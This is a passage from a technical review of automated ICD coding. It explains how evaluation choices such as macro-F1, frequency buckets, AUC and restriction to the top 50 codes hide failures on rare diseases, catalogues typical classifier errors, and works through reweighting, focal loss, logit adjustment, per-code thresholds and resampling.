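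*Entity Anchored ICD Coding* (2022) averages macro-F1 only over codes that appear in the test set. The formula in *Effective Medical Code Prediction via Label Internal Alignment* (2023) divides by the total number of codes, including those absent from the test set. Leaving absent codes out seems fairer, because a code with no test cases can never score above zero. If 0/0 counts as zero, false alarms on such codes don't change macro-F1 under either convention.

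Researchers also use different formulas for macro F1. The ordinary formula averages the F1 scores of all codes, but some researchers average precision and recall over all codes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that this second formula never gives a lower score than the first and can give one up to 0.5 higher. Switching from the second formula to the first therefore can't explain why Edin's correction raised the scores.

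The gap is widest when some codes have high precision and low recall and others have the reverse. In an example from Opitz and Burst, two classes each have an F1 of 0.02, but the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall is 0.505. The gap also widens when a classifier assigns rare codes sparingly. In the third row of the table above, each rare code has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and the alternative formula gives 0.30 instead of 0.25. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, as Liu and Nguyen do.

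The length of the code list matters even more. PLM-ICD's macro-F1 drops from 21.1% on the 8,000 frequent codes to 4.9% on all 26,000, while micro-F1 hardly changes (58.5% and 57.0%). The two results come from different groups that prepared the data differently, but most of the drop comes from averaging over more codes. If the 18,143 additional codes all scored zero and the rest still averaged 21.1%, the overall average would be 6.4%.

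Some studies compute an F1 score for each note and average the scores. *LearnActCoder* (2026) reports 46.7% by this measure on 500 MIMIC-III notes and warns against ranking it directly against published micro-F1 and macro-F1 scores. Common codes dominate this average much as they dominate micro-F1, because most of the codes on a typical note are common.

### Scores by frequency bucket

To see where a model fails, researchers can group codes into buckets by number of training cases and score each bucket separately. The boundaries vary between studies. Eng and colleagues count a code with 60 training cases as rare, but Liu and Nguyen do not. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* (2024) uses percentiles, such as the 10% of codes with the fewest training cases. The same percentile can correspond to very different case counts in another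 dataset.

A miss belongs in the bucket of the code that the model missed, but a false alarm could be counted in more than one bucket. Eng and colleagues count it in the bucket of the code that the model assigned. If a model assigns ordinary chronic kidney disease instead of a rare inherited kidney disease, the rare bucket gains a miss and the common bucket gains a false alarm. This rule is practical because MIMIC's codes apply to a whole note, so if a note has three missed codes and four false ones, the data don't show which false code replaced which missed one.

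One could also score every decision on the notes that contain a rare code, including false alarms with common codes. Suppose these notes have 20 cases of rare codes. The model finds 8 and misses 12, and it makes 4 false alarms with rare codes and 12 with common ones. Eng's rule counts only the 4 false alarms with rare codes, so F1 for rare codes is 16/(16 + 4 + 12), or 0.50. If all 16 false alarms count, F1 is 0.36. Recall is 0.40 either way, so it is safer to compare recall when a study doesn't report its rule.

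Rare codes are not the same as rare diseases, so a researcher studying rare diseases could use Orphanet's mapping to find the codes that correspond to them and score those codes separately.

### Too few test cases

A random test set has few cases of rare codes because the whole dataset has few. If 15% of notes go into the test set, a code with ten notes will have 1.5 test cases on average and a 20% chance of having none. A code with three notes has a 61% chance of having none, and half of the ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV have three notes or fewer.

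Removing the rarest codes makes performance on rare diseases only slightly easier to measure. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment* uses a version of MIMIC-III that keeps only codes with ten or more cases. In that version, the least frequent 10% of codes have only one to four test cases each, while the most frequent 10% have between 55 and 2,228.

Choosing test notes that contain rare codes gives more cases, but it also inflates precision. A model might find 80% of the cases of a rare code and raise a false alarm on one in every 1,000 other notes. Among 100,000 ordinary notes with ten cases, it would make 8 correct assignments and about 100 false ones, a precision of 7%. If a researcher kept all ten cases but only 990 of the other notes, the same model's precision would rise to 89%. Results from such a sample, like Eng's 150 notes, are useful for comparing systems on the same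 notes but don't show how many false alarms a hospital would get.

With a single test case, a code's measured recall can only be 0% or 100%. If the model finds that case, the 95% confidence interval for the code's true recall runs from 2.5% to 100%. With two cases, both found, it runs from 16% to 100%. Individual scores for such rare codes are almost uninformative, but a score pooled across many codes can be fairly precise. For 1,000 codes with one test case each and a true recall of 20%, the pooled score's margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points if the cases are independent.

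Cases of rare codes in a test set often aren't independent, because one patient's note can have several rare codes. The usual remedy is the bootstrap. Eng and colleagues resampled the test notes with replacement 10,000 times, recomputed the scores each time and took the range containing the middle 95% of results. PLM-ICD's F1 on codes with up to 100 training cases had an interval of 0.17 to 0.28, about twice as wide as the interval for codes with more than 1,000 (0.63 to 0.68). These intervals account for the choice of test notes but not for the randomness of training. Liu and Nguyen averaged three training runs to reduce the effect of that randomness.

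A code that appears in only one test note is absent from about 37% of bootstrap samples, so the choice between counting absent codes as zero and leaving them out affects the confidence interval for macro-F1 as well as the score.

The same model can also get a lower macro-F1 just because the test set has fewer cases of a code. If the model finds half of all cases of that code and never raises a false alarm, its F1 for the code is close to 0.67 when there are many test cases. With only one test case, F1 is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.50.

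### AUC and precision at k

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen note with a code gets a higher score for that code than a randomly chosen note without it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC for a code that it never assigns.

Suppose a code appears on 10 of 100,000 notes, and a model ranks all ten directly behind 2,000 notes without the code. The AUC is 0.98, because each of the ten still outranks 98% of the notes without the code. But finding the ten would mean reading 2,010 notes, of which only 0.5% have the code. If the model is well calibrated, it gives the ten notes a probability of about 0.5%, far too low for it to assign the code.

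CoRelation, a model that uses relations between codes, has an AUC of 97.2% averaged over all 26,000 ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, but a macro-F1 of 6.3%.

Gan and colleagues recommend reporting the area under the precision-recall curve as well. A common way to calculate it is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a true case appears. In the example, average precision is 0.003.

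Gan and colleagues point out that PLM-ICD has a macro AUC above 95% but a mean average precision below 70% on all three of Edin's datasets. This mean average precision is probably an average over notes, in which case common codes dominate it too, although Gan and colleagues describe it as an average over codes. Liu and Nguyen list it among the measures that rank codes within a note, and a value of 61.9% would be surprisingly high for an average over codes with a macro-F1 of 21.1%. To measure performance on rare codes, researchers have to calculate average precision separately for each code.

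Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scored codes for a note that are correct. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) reports it as a measure for assisted coding, in which a coder reviews a fixed number of suggestions. CoRelation's precision at 8 is 70.0%, so between five and six of its top eight suggestions are correct on average. Because a MIMIC record has about 14 codes, a model can get a perfect score by suggesting eight correct common codes, even if it misses every rare code on the note.

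Recall at k is the share of a note's codes that appear among a classifier's top k suggestions. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) argues that recall matters more than precision in a clinical setting, because finding a missing code can take much longer than rejecting a wrong suggestion. It also notes that studies use inconsistent values of k. If a note has 14 codes, recall at 5 can't exceed 36%. Missing a rare code lowers recall no more than missing a common one, but calculating recall for rare codes only would show how well the classifier finds them.

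### Credit for near misses

ICD codes form a hierarchy, but ordinary scores penalize all wrong codes equally. If a patient has endomyocardial fibrosis (ICD-9 code 425.0), assigning the closely related endocardial fibroelastosis (425.3) lowers the score as much as assigning tobacco use disorder (305.1). Falis, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed CoPHE (count-preserving hierarchical evaluation), a score that gives partial credit for closely related codes.

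At each level of the hierarchy, CoPHE counts how many of a note's predicted codes ($x$) and true codes ($y$) fall under each heading, and sets

$$TP = \min(x, y), \qquad FP = \max(x-y, 0), \qquad FN = \max(y-x, 0).$$

In Falis's worked example, a model predicts 364.11, 364.21, 364.3 and 364.41, while the record has 364.11, 364.24 and 364.9. Only one code matches exactly, which gives an ordinary F1 of 0.29. Heading 364 covers all four predicted codes and all three true ones, so at that level CoPHE counts three correct assignments and one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.86. Adding up the counts from all three levels gives an F1 of 0.63. An older method checks only whether a heading occurs, so it would score the prediction as perfect at level 364 even though the model predicted one code too many.

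Falis and colleagues tested CoPHE on three models with the 50 most frequent MIMIC-III codes. It raised F1 by two to three points and did not change the models' ranking. This is weak evidence about rare codes, where near misses are probably more common and more informative. *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022) describes a related tool, a confusion matrix that separates mistakes within a family of codes from mistakes outside it.

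Partial credit for a code in the right family suits assisted coding, since the coder can then look up the exact code. It can mislead in a study of rare diseases, because a model that always assigns the most common code of a family gets full credit at the family level without ever identifying the rare members. Falis and colleagues recommend using hierarchical scores alongside ordinary ones.

### Benchmarks without a tail

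Scores do not reflect failures on codes that researchers removed beforehand. Of the 25 coding studies that Gan and colleagues reviewed, 11 reported no results for the full code list, and eight of these used only the 50 most frequent codes. Another four reported results for both the full list and the top 50 but based their main claims on the top 50.

Some studies use only the most frequent codes because so many of the others are rare. *TransICD* (2021) uses the top 50 because 87.5% of MIMIC-III codes appear on fewer than 100 notes. *TreeMAN* (2023) also uses the top 50, because its method is hard to apply to codes with fewer than ten cases. Even separate scores for each code don't measure performance on rare diseases if the list includes only common codes. *ShifaMind* (2026) reports F1 for each of its codes, but hypokalaemia, one of the less frequent ones, has 9,735 cases.

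Gan and colleagues report that the top 50 codes make up 33.9% of all code assignments in MIMIC-III, and that no hospital stay has only top-50 codes. Even the top 800 codes fully cover only 20.5% of stays. Results on the top 50 codes also don't reliably predict which model is better on the full list. Among the six models in Edin's benchmark, a plain convolutional network ranks fourth by macro AUC on the top 50 and last on the full list.

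Requiring a minimum number of cases per code is a milder restriction, but a minimum of ten still removes about 70% of the ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV. Merging categories can also hide rare diseases. In a Polish cardiology study, researchers merged 150 diagnosis categories, which together held 4% of the cases, into a single class called "other". A model can do well on such a class without identifying any of the conditions in it.

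*Towards Semi-Structured Automatic ICD Coding via Tree-based Contrastive Learning* (2023) includes a test on 50 MIMIC-III codes that each occur fewer than ten times. The test is useful for comparing methods, but the 50 codes have at most 450 cases between them, and the model only has to choose among rare codes. In real coding, it would also have to consider thousands of other codes.

### What to report

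Gan and colleagues make eight recommendations, several about evaluation. They advise researchers not to rely on the top 50 codes alone, to report scores that don't depend on a threshold, and to add measures hospitals use for human coders. One of these is the exact match rate, the share of stays for which the whole set of codes is right. Another is the Jaccard score, which divides the number of codes shared by the predicted and true sets by the number of distinct codes in the two sets combined. PLM-ICD's Jaccard score on MIMIC-IV's ICD-10 notes is 42%. Gan and colleagues also want evaluations to include the order of the codes, because the first diagnosis usually matters most for payment.

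The exact match rate is unusually sensitive to rare codes. About a quarter of the ICD-10 summaries have at least one code with fewer than ten cases, so a model that never assigns such codes can't get more than about 75% of summaries completely right. The Jaccard score is much less sensitive, since missing one code out of 14 lowers it only to 0.93. The review's eight recommendations don't include reporting separate scores for rare codes, which is surprising given how much of the review is about them.

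A report on a clinical text classifier should therefore contain at least:

- the number of codes, any minimum case count, and the share of codes and cases that the researchers dropped or merged
- micro-F1 and macro-F1, with the formula for macro-F1 and the treatment of codes that have no test cases
- precision, recall and F1 by frequency bucket, with the boundaries, the number of codes and test cases in each bucket, and the rule for false alarms
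- the share of codes that the model never assigned
- average precision for rare codes, the thresholds and how the researchers chose them, and calibration (how well the stated probabilities match reality)
- confidence intervals from resampling patients, or notes if each patient has only one
- separate results for codes that stand for rare diseases, if the report makes any claim about them

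## Errors that classifiers make on rare diseases

Cheng and colleagues used PLM-CA, a variant of PLM-ICD from Edin's group, as a baseline on two datasets. They divided the diagnosis codes into five groups by how often they occur and scored the model on each. On ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, its micro-F1 was 0.598 for the most common codes, those with more than 500 training cases, and 0.023 for codes with one to ten.

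| Training cases per code | MIMIC-III codes (ICD-9) | Micro-F1 | MIMIC-IV codes (ICD-10) | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 283 | 0.684 | 480 | 0.598 |
| 101–500 | 737 | 0.508 | 1,067 | 0.425 |
| 51–100 | 513 | 0.413 | 960 | 0.273 |
| 11–50 | 1,823 | 0.293 | 3,906 | 0.153 |
| 1–10 | 5,336 | 0.029 | 19,532 | 0.023 |

The bottom row covers three-quarters of the MIMIC-IV codes in the table. PLM-CA's F1 of 0.023 there would mean that it found about 1 in 86 cases if it raised no false alarms, and it may have found somewhat more if it raised some. The other models in the comparison use outside knowledge about the codes and do better on these codes, but the best still reaches an F1 of only 0.204.

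With the same number of training cases, codes score lower in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III. This may be partly due to the prior, because 30 cases are a smaller share of 122,000 notes than of 53,000. ICD-10 also splits many conditions into more similar codes, which could lower scores too, and the bucket scores can't separate the two effects.

### What the errors look like

The simplest error is to omit the rare code. A patient in MIMIC-III who drank bleach has ICD-9 code 983.9, the toxic effect of an unspecified caustic substance. The discharge summary mentions the "actual drinking of bleach", but GKI-ICD, the strongest earlier model in Cheng's comparison, did not assign the code. To do so, it would have had to connect bleach with caustic substances after seeing very few examples.

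Models can also miss a rare disease that the note names. In *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification*, Duque, Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested several classifiers on the records of children in Madrid. One note about a premature baby gives the diagnosis as "sd prader. willi", meaning Prader-Willi syndrome. Two fine-tuned classifiers, RoBERTa and Longformer, classified the child as having none of the diseases on their list. The stray full stop may have caused the error, since the dataset has only 37 children with the syndrome.

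Classifiers sometimes assign a related code that is more common or less specific than the correct one. Searle and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran MedCAT, a tool that links phrases to medical concepts, on the diagnosis lists in MIMIC-III summaries. It suggested unspecified septicaemia unusually often, probably because the lists contained only "sepsis" while the specific form appeared elsewhere in the note. MedCAT works mainly from a dictionary, so case counts did not cause this error. In a trained classifier, imbalanced data can also contribute to the error when the unspecified code is the more frequent one.

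A model may also add a disease because it often accompanies the patient's other conditions. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 large language models whether intensive-care patients had a given disease. Gemini 2.5 diagnosed a sleep disorder in a 78-year-old man with sepsis and dementia, reasoning that such illnesses and the intensive-care unit disturb sleep. Yu and colleagues sorted 128,904 wrong answers by the reasoning behind them and attributed 22.7% to this kind of error. GKI-ICD seems to make a similar error. When it scored a note for endoscopy of the small intestine, it gave the most weight to words such as "antrum", which is part of the stomach.

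Finally, a classifier may assign a patient a disease that someone else had. One of the Madrid records mentions an earlier pregnancy that ended because the fetus had tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect. Every classifier that Duque and colleagues describe for this case assigned the defect to the child.

### Few studies count the confusions

It is hard to measure how often each of these errors happens. Eng and colleagues write that systematic analyses of how coding models fail are still limited. Because each discharge summary has many codes, researchers can't match wrong codes to missing ones.

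Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* by using short Russian diagnosis phrases with one code each, so every miss is also a false alarm for another code. They trained their system on 8,552 phrases and tested it on 1,511. Its first stage predicts only the first letter of the code, which roughly corresponds to a chapter of ICD-10.

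Frequent letters appeared too often among the predictions and rare letters too seldom. Many of the errors on rare letters (those with no more than 250 cases) were predictions of frequent letters. Recall rose strongly with the number of cases, while precision depended on it much less. This pattern is expected if the main problem with rare classes is that classifiers miss them.

The second stage predicts the three-character code. Its top-ranked code was correct for 74.3% of the test phrases, and the correct code was among its top ten for 93.1%. So in nearly three-quarters of the errors, the correct code was still in the top ten.

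These results reveal little about how often models confuse closely related diseases, because a model that mistakes one inherited metabolic disorder for another still gets the first letter of the ICD-10 code, E, right. Other error counts also leave this unclear. *LearnActCoder* attributes 68.2% of its coding agent's 1,028 mismatches to over-coding, under-coding, the wrong type of code or the wrong level of detail, but doesn't separate rare codes from common ones. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) sorts wrong diagnoses by whether the predicted and true diseases fall in the same ICD-10 chapter, but can't do this for a substantial fraction of the errors because at least one of the two diseases has no ICD-10 code.

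### Leaning towards "healthy"

The 13 language models in SUP-MIMIC were much better at ruling a disease out than at recognising it. They identified between 23% (Mistral-7B) and 50% (GPT-4o) of the patients who had the disease, and correctly ruled it out in between 69% and 85% of those who did not. Yu and colleagues call this a healthy bias, but "healthy" here only means free of that one disease, since all the patients were in intensive care.

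The models had particular trouble with unusual cases. In one task, Yu and colleagues paired patients who had the same disease but very different test results, and no model recognised the disease in more than 53% of these patients. Part of the bias came from the classification threshold. When the researchers lowered it from 0.5 to the point where false positives and false negatives were equally common, between 0.43 and 0.48, the models found 10 to 15 percentage points more of the sick patients.

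SUP-MIMIC is only indirect evidence about rare diseases in clinical text. The models' inputs were 448 measurements and scores from the first day in intensive care, not notes, and Yu and colleagues left out diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

The Madrid study found a similar bias in notes about rare diseases. Duque and colleagues used Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, to assign each of 1,900 children one of 19 diseases or "None". Judging by its precision and recall, the model chose "None" for about 500 children before fine-tuning and about 1,090 afterwards. The bias may have come from the training data, where "None" is the most common label, with 593 children. Fine-tuning raised overall accuracy from 39% to 68%, but the tuned model still chose "None" for about 42% of the children who had one of the diseases, compared with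 19% for Longformer.

### Wording and coding habits

As in the Danish data, case counts leave a lot unexplained, even among very common codes. F1 for the 50 codes in *ShifaMind* ranges from 0.46 to 0.91, as these eight examples show:

| Code | Admissions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z95.1 coronary bypass graft | 11,267 | 0.91 |
| E03.9 hypothyroidism | 27,999 | 0.90 |
| M10.9 gout | 11,531 | 0.78 |
| D62 anaemia after acute blood loss | 19,356 | 0.73 |
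| Z87.891 past nicotine dependence | 62,803 | 0.55 |
| D64.9 anaemia, unspecified | 21,137 | 0.50 |
| D69.6 low platelet count, unspecified | 11,260 | 0.49 |
| D72.829 raised white cell count | 9,435 | 0.46 |

The admission counts probably include hospital stays without a discharge summary, because they add up to about twice as many codes per note as the model's recall and precision imply. That doesn't affect the comparison much, because past nicotine dependence has more than five times as many cases as the bypass graft and a far lower score.

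Distinctive wording is one likely reason. Doctors usually record past bypass surgery as some form of "bypass" or "CABG", and these phrases rarely mean anything else. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) concludes that simple rules may be enough for codes with little variety in their wording. A smoking history, by contrast, can be written in many ways, and the model also has to distinguish past smokers from current ones. Current cigarette dependence, which has its own code, scores only 0.54.

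Inconsistent labels also cause errors. Nearly every hospital discharge summary contains blood counts, but coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis from a test result unless a doctor has written it down. Two notes with the same low platelet count can therefore have different labels, and a model that predicts the diagnosis from the count will often be wrong.

Some codes have almost no basis in the text. Coders often add a place-of-occurrence code, for example, because the guidelines require it, even if nothing in the note prompts them to. *ShifaMind* originally included two codes for the place where an injury happened and one for contact with COVID-19. The model's F1 on them was close to zero, and the researchers replaced them with other codes. Eng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in PLM-ICD, whose micro-F1 on codes with more than 1,000 training cases was 0.656 overall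 but only 0.435 for injuries and their external causes.

*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) attributes the remaining errors on low-frequency codes more to ambiguous documentation than to scarce data alone. Its evidence is that F1 varies widely among low-frequency categories but is consistently high among high-frequency ones. However, scores based on few test cases also vary widely by chance, which weakens this evidence. Ambiguity and scarcity also make each other worse, because a model needs more examples to learn a code that doctors describe in many ways.

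### When the labels are wrong

Some of the errors counted in these scores are coders' mistakes. Searle and colleagues ran MedCAT on the diagnosis lists found in 92% of MIMIC-III summaries and looked for diagnoses with no matching code in the record. Their estimate that up to 35% of cases were missing covers only the ten most frequent codes. High blood pressure had 3,312 potentially missing cases, or 16%. A student and a professional coder checked samples of the suggested additions and judged 88% correct.

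Longer diagnosis lists tended to have more missing codes (a correlation of 0.50). Searle and colleagues suggest that coders under time pressure overlook more in complicated cases. A rare disease near the end of a long list may be especially likely to be missed, but their analysis covered only the 400 most frequent codes, so it can't show how often this happens.

Missing labels distort a classifier's score. Suppose coders miss 30% of the true cases of a disease, and a perfect model finds every true case. Measured against the coders' labels, the model has 100% recall but only 70% precision, for an F1 of 0.82, because the cases the coders missed count as false positives.

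The model also learns to omit the code. A note gets the label only if the patient has the disease and the coder records it. If coders miss a share $m$ of cases at random, and $p(x)$ is the true probability of the disease given the note, the ideal model learns

$$q(x) = (1-m)\,p(x).$$

With $m = 0.3$ and a threshold of 0.5, the model assigns the code only when the true probability is above 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. A common disease that the note states plainly still gets its code, since its learned probability is 0.7.

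For a rare disease, the loss can be much worse than this average. Suppose exactly three training notes name the disease, and all three patients have it. If the coder missed one of them, the probability of the code given the name is 67%. If the coder missed two, it is 33%, and an ideal model will omit the code even when the note names the disease. With 30% of labels missing at random, about 22% of diseases with three true cases keep at most one label.

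As in MIMIC-IV, labels can also reflect information that the model never receives. In Madrid, experts confirmed diagnoses from each child's complete hospital and primary-care record, but the classifiers received only primary-care notes. One excerpt mentions only a child's referral for craniosynostosis screening, which checks whether the bones of the skull have fused too early. The trained classifiers output "None", which is a sensible reading of the excerpt but counted as an error under the experts' label.

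### Nineteen rare diseases in Madrid

The Madrid data are a realistic example of what a researcher might have to work with. Duque and colleagues started from 249,950 paediatric notes about 86,343 children with congenital malformations. They searched the notes for about 20,900 disease names and synonyms from Orphanet, and four health professionals then checked the matches for 19 diseases of interest to Spain's national registry. This left 1,900 children, each with one label. The label "None" mostly means that a disease name appeared in the notes but the professionals ruled the disease out.

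The table shows F1 for the dictionary search and for three fine-tuned models. Duque and colleagues tested the models by five-fold cross-validation, training five times on four-fifths of the children and testing each time on the rest.

| Disease | Children | Dictionary | RoBERTa | Longformer | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 19 | 593 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Congenital hypothyroidism | 305 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
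| Craniosynostosis | 265 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Renal dysplasia | 233 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Tetralogy of Fallot | 179 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Phenylketonuria | 55 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Prader-Willi syndrome | 37 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Williams syndrome | 33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Marfan syndrome | 32 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Tuberous sclerosis | 30 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
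| Osteogenesis imperfecta | 29 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Beckwith-Wiedemann syndrome | 28 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Cystic fibrosis | 23 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Turner syndrome | 22 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Angelman syndrome | 17 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Distal arthrogryposis | 11 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Retinitis pigmentosa | 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaucher disease | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
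| Dystrophic epidermolysis bullosa | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Scleroderma | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Longformer has the best micro-F1 (0.79, against 0.67 for the dictionary), but the dictionary has the best macro-F1. Averaging the scores in the table gives 0.66 for the dictionary and 0.51 for Longformer. The dictionary needs no training cases, so it can find a disease that only two children have. It also has an advantage in this comparison because the same search helped to select the children.

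Duque and colleagues suggest about 25 cases as the minimum for training, since every disease on which RoBERTa and Longformer failed had fewer. Turner syndrome is an exception. Both models score 0.93 on it with 22 cases, but zero on cystic fibrosis with 23. The wording of the notes may explain the difference. The dictionary search found all 22 children with Turner syndrome but only 4 of the 23 with cystic fibrosis, so the notes must usually describe cystic fibrosis in terms the search misses. The usual Spanish abbreviation, FQ, may be part of the reason, because the search ignores single words of three letters or fewer.

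The last few rows are very weak evidence about the models. Only one child has scleroderma, and that child can't be in both the training and test data. RoBERTa and Longformer therefore had no way to identify the disease, while Llama 3 could at least pick it from the list of names in its instructions.

### Consequences for patients, statistics and payment

These studies document diagnoses that models missed in old records. None followed patients, registries or hospital payments to see what the errors led to, so the harm that would follow if hospitals relied on such models has to be inferred.

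How much a missed rare disease harms patients depends largely on the classifier's task. When a model codes a finished record, the doctor already knows the diagnosis, and a missing code is unlikely to change the treatment during that stay. The missing code could matter later if the health service uses codes to find patients for follow-up or support. Duque and colleagues give this as a reason to look for unrecorded cases. A model that helps with diagnosis could do more direct harm, because a false negative might delay a test or treatment.

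Classifier errors would distort the statistics for some diseases more than others. If Madrid's registry had counted cases with Longformer alone, it would have recorded about 288 children with congenital hypothyroidism instead of 305. That undercount would have been larger if false alarms had not partly made up for missed cases. The registry would have missed all 23 children with cystic fibrosis. Hospitals could make the problem worse by training new models on codes suggested by older ones, since each round would leave fewer examples of the rare codes.

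Rare diseases are already lost from statistics even when no classifier is used, and unlike the harms above, this loss is documented. The coding system in Madrid's primary-care records has no specific codes for many rare diseases, which is one reason the region keeps a separate registry.

In the United States, a missed diagnosis costs the hospital money only if including it would have moved the stay into a better-paid group. Among the risks of automation, *ShifaMind* lists coding errors that carry over into billing or research and coders who accept a model's suggestions uncritically, but it estimates neither. Any estimate would also have to allow for human error. Searle and colleagues cite two reviews of British hospital coding. One found accuracy between 50% and 98%, and the other found error rates between 1% and 46%.

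## Reweighting, resampling and thresholds, and their cost at real prevalence

The simplest remedies for missed rare codes keep the existing training notes and change only how much each one counts. They can offset the class prior, but they can't teach a model wording that those notes don't contain. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 coding studies. The most common approach was changing the model's architecture, which 13 studies did. Nine used threshold tuning or calibration, and seven used special loss functions. Class weights and undersampling were less common.

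### Weights in the loss

Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies the loss on each training note by a weight that is larger for rarer classes. With $N$ notes, $K$ classes and $n_y$ notes in class $y$, a common choice is

$$w_y = \frac{N}{K\,n_y}.$$

In the earlier example, 1,000 notes had disease A and 10 had disease B. The weights are 0.505 for A and 50.5 for B, so each B note counts 100 times as much as an A note. If the true probability of B is $q$ and B notes count $w$ times as much as A notes, an ideal model now learns

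$$\frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q},$$

which multiplies the odds of B by $w$. The phrase that gave B odds of 0.2, or 17%, now gives it odds of 20, or 95%, as if the two diseases were equally common.

Full inverse weights become extreme for very rare codes. If a code appears on 10 of 100,000 notes, each of the ten has to count 9,999 times as much as a note without the code, and so does any note that has the code by mistake. Blanchard and colleagues used a milder, logarithmic version in their work on cancer pathology reports:

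$$w_y = \log\frac{\mu N}{n_y},$$

with $\mu = 0.15$ and no weight below 1. In a collection of 100,000 reports, a class with 50 reports gets a weight of 5.7 and a class with 10,000 gets 1. Full inverse weights would differ by a factor of 200.

Weights also lose much of their effect if a large network fits every training note almost perfectly, because the loss on each note is then close to zero and multiplying it by a weight of 100 changes little.

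### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the influence of notes that the model already gets right, whatever their class. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is $p$ for a note with the code and $1-p$ for a note without it. The loss is

$$-(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is often 2. With $\gamma = 0$ it is the ordinary cross-entropy.

Suppose a code appears on 10 of 100,000 notes and the model gives every note a 1% probability of having it. The ordinary loss adds up to 46 for the ten notes with the code and 1,005 for the rest. With focal loss, the totals are 45 and 0.1, so the ten notes account for almost all of the loss.

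Focal loss emphasizes any note where the model is badly wrong, including notes where the coder forgot the code. It also distorts the probabilities. With $\gamma = 2$, an ideal model gives a probability of about 15% where the true one is 1%. But focal loss never moves an ideal model's probability across 50%, so it wouldn't change that model's decisions at a threshold of 0.5. If it helps at that threshold, it does so by changing what an imperfect model learns from the notes.

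### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment subtracts the prior directly. Instead of the logit $f_y(x)$, the classifier compares

$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y,$$

where $\pi_y$ is the class prior and $\tau$ sets how much of it to remove. In the example, B's logit is 1.6 below A's. Subtracting the log priors with $\tau = 1$ raises B by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ relative to A, which puts it 3.0 ahead and gives it a probability of 95%. With $\tau = 0.5$ the probability is 67%. When a note can have many codes, the term to subtract for code $i$ is $\tau\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}$.

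A researcher can make this adjustment after training and keep the original probabilities. Menon and colleagues also describe a version for training, which adds the log prior to each logit inside the loss so that the network doesn't have to learn the prior.

### A separate threshold for each code

With a separate threshold for each code, the model assigns code $i$ if $p_i > t_i$. This gives the same decisions as shifting the logit. For example, setting $t_i$ to the code's prior is equivalent to full logit adjustment with a threshold of 0.5. For a code that appears on 10 of 100,000 notes, $t_i$ would be 0.0001.

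Researchers more often choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on notes set aside for tuning. There is a simple rule for where it should lie. A code's F1 is $2TP$ divided by the number of true cases plus the number of assigned ones. Assigning the code to one more note with probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p > F_1/2$. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the best threshold is therefore half the best F1 that the model can reach on that code:

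| Best possible F1 for the code | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 |

The same rule applies to micro-F1, so a single threshold for a model with a micro-F1 of 0.58 should be about 0.29. This is too high for codes that the model predicts poorly, which include most rare ones. Tangudomkit and colleagues note that setting a separate threshold for each code may improve macro-F1 without changing the model.

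Choosing a separate threshold for each code is difficult when codes are rare. Most codes with three notes have none in the tuning set. If a code has one, the threshold with the best F1 lies just below that note's score, whether the score is high or low. One threshold for each frequency bucket would fit each code less closely but be more stable.

### Copying and discarding notes

Resampling changes the training data. Random oversampling copies cases of the rare class until the classes are the same size, and random undersampling discards cases of the common class. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* with 100 patients who have a condition and 1,900 who don't. Oversampling repeats each of the 100 about 19 times, while undersampling discards 1,800 of the 1,900.

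The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates new cases between existing ones. It takes a rare case $x$, picks one of its nearest neighbours $x'$ among the other rare cases (usually from the closest five), and computes

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,(x' - x),$$

with $\lambda$ a random number between 0 and 1. If two patients have potassium levels of 5.0 and 6.0 and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the new patient has a level of 5.3.

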